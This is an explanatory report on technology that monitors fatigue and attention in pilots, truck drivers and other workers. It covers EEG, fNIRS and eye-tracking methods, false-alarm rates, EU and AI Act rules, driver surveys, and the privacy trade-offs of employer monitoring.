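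Another EEG method uses flickering light. A light that flickers 14 times a second produces brain waves of the same frequency, which weaken as attention drifts. Designers could make each cockpit instrument flicker almost unnoticeably at its own frequency, then use the pilot's brain waves to estimate which instruments the pilot is attending to. This could reveal attention at the edge of the pilot's vision, which an eye tracker can't detect.

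Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to measure oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain. Movement and electrical noise affect it less than they affect EEG, but the results so far conflict. Some studies of simulated driving found that blood oxygen rose as people tired, and another found that it fell. An experiment with 90 minutes of simulated flight found no consistent trend. Sunlight and the forces of flight can also disturb the measurement.

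Eye tracking is the easiest of these methods to fit into a cockpit, since a camera can work from a distance. Hamann and colleagues cite a system that detected signs of fatigue, such as yawning, in webcam images with over 96% accuracy. But findings conflict on whether some eye measures rise or fall with fatigue, and glasses, glare and head movements can interfere. Combining the sensors would require software that can synchronize and interpret their signals during flight.

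Hamann and colleagues conclude that no operational pilot-monitoring system exists yet, and they know of no hardware or software that fully meets a cockpit's requirements. Most studies process their data after the experiment and report group averages, but a cockpit system must assess an individual pilot immediately. It would probably need to be calibrated for each pilot, perhaps often. EEG and fNIRS also require a cap or headband that the pilot can wear comfortably for an entire flight and remove quickly in an emergency.

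The researchers recommend introducing monitoring in four stages. Airlines would first use it in ground training, then add the recordings to the aircraft's flight data. Later systems would adapt cockpit warnings to the pilot's state, and in the final stage the aircraft could temporarily take control from an incapacitated pilot. This order gives the monitor more authority only after developers have more evidence about its errors.

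They also say a useful monitor must "leave no room for false detections", which no real detector can achieve. A detector that checked the pilot once a minute and raised a false alarm in only one check out of 1,000 would still have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm on a ten-hour flight, if its errors were independent. That might be tolerable for a message suggesting a break, but hardly for a system that takes over the aircraft.

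In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study of airline flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise. The agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights were as safe as those with two active pilots. Fatigue and the detection of an incapacitated pilot were among the unresolved problems.

A fatigue monitor that replaces a copilot needs to be better than one in a car. A solo driver has no other monitor, so a detector that catches 40% of drowsy episodes can still help. Suppose a copilot would notice 80% of the times a colleague became dangerously tired. Replacing the copilot with the same detector would raise the share of missed episodes from 20% to 60%, and would also remove the person who could take over.

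### Privacy and the employer

The European rules for drowsiness detectors and distraction monitors in cars allow continuous recording only of data that the system needs to function, and require the system to operate in a closed system. The drowsiness detector must be able to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. The distraction monitor can use a camera but must not identify the driver. In the Australian trial, by contrast, video left the truck and the employer learned about the event. Sharing this information made the monitor most effective but also reduced the driver's privacy the most.

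The EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, define emotions to include states such as anger, sadness and satisfaction, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. They mention systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents as an example of what the definition excludes. An employer can therefore use a drowsiness camera without breaching this ban, but data protection law still applies.

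The distinction is less clear for a camera that does more than detect fatigue. If a vendor updated the software to estimate whether a driver was angry or bored, the employer would probably need to show that it used those estimates for safety. Neither attention nor trust appears in the recitals. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also requires biometric data, such as facial images, so software that infers a worker's frustration from the wording of typed messages probably falls outside it.

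Drivers have reasons both to want their fatigue noticed and to hide it. In *Driver Fatigue in European Road Transport* (2021), a report by the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), 30% of truck drivers and 24% of bus and coach drivers said they had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous year. Interviews suggested that drivers were generally afraid to report such incidents in case it affected their jobs. A camera can detect an episode that a driver would not report, but a driver who expects punishment also has a reason to evade the camera.

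Support for monitoring depends on who runs it. Participants in the Australian trucking study *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* (2025) strongly supported fatigue monitoring within their own companies, but 23 objected to a network of roadside enforcement cameras. These cameras record when a truck passes, so the authorities can check whether the driver has taken a continuous seven-hour rest in each 24-hour period.

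Some participants thought the cameras made fatigue worse. If a tired driver stops for four hours, starting 14 hours into a 24-hour period, only six hours remain, which is too few for the required rest. The driver may therefore keep going instead of taking a useful nap. The cameras accurately measure compliance with the rest rule, but compliance is a poor proxy for how tired the driver is. *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a report by the Australian truck regulator, NHVR, favors management working with drivers over imposing the technology on them.

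In 2026, the University of Essex asked a focus group about an imaginary logistics company that used eye tracking to detect fatigue in drivers, warehouse staff and office workers. The five participants were invited experts in fields such as AI policy, workplace safety and investment, so their views don't show what monitored workers would think. The experts accepted limited use in safety-critical work if the company protected workers' privacy, used the data only for safety and had strong evidence that the technology worked. They opposed covert monitoring and any use of the results to discipline workers.

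The group also questioned whether better safety figures would show that the detector worked, since people may behave differently when watched. It worried that a company might treat fatigue as a worker's personal failing when the cause was a badly designed shift. It suggested using the data to find patterns and improve working conditions, which might require only totals by route or shift. A manager could use totals to see that a night route needs an extra stop, but alerting a driver who is falling asleep requires monitoring that driver in real time.

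The experts also wanted workers to be able to challenge a fatigue classification. That may conflict with deleting the data quickly, because a driver who says they were looking down at the dashboard may need the video to prove it. But if the video is kept, the employer could later use it to discipline the driver. A company could reduce this risk by having an outside body store each clip for a short time and release it only at the driver's request. The employer would receive only the time of the alarm and the recommended break.
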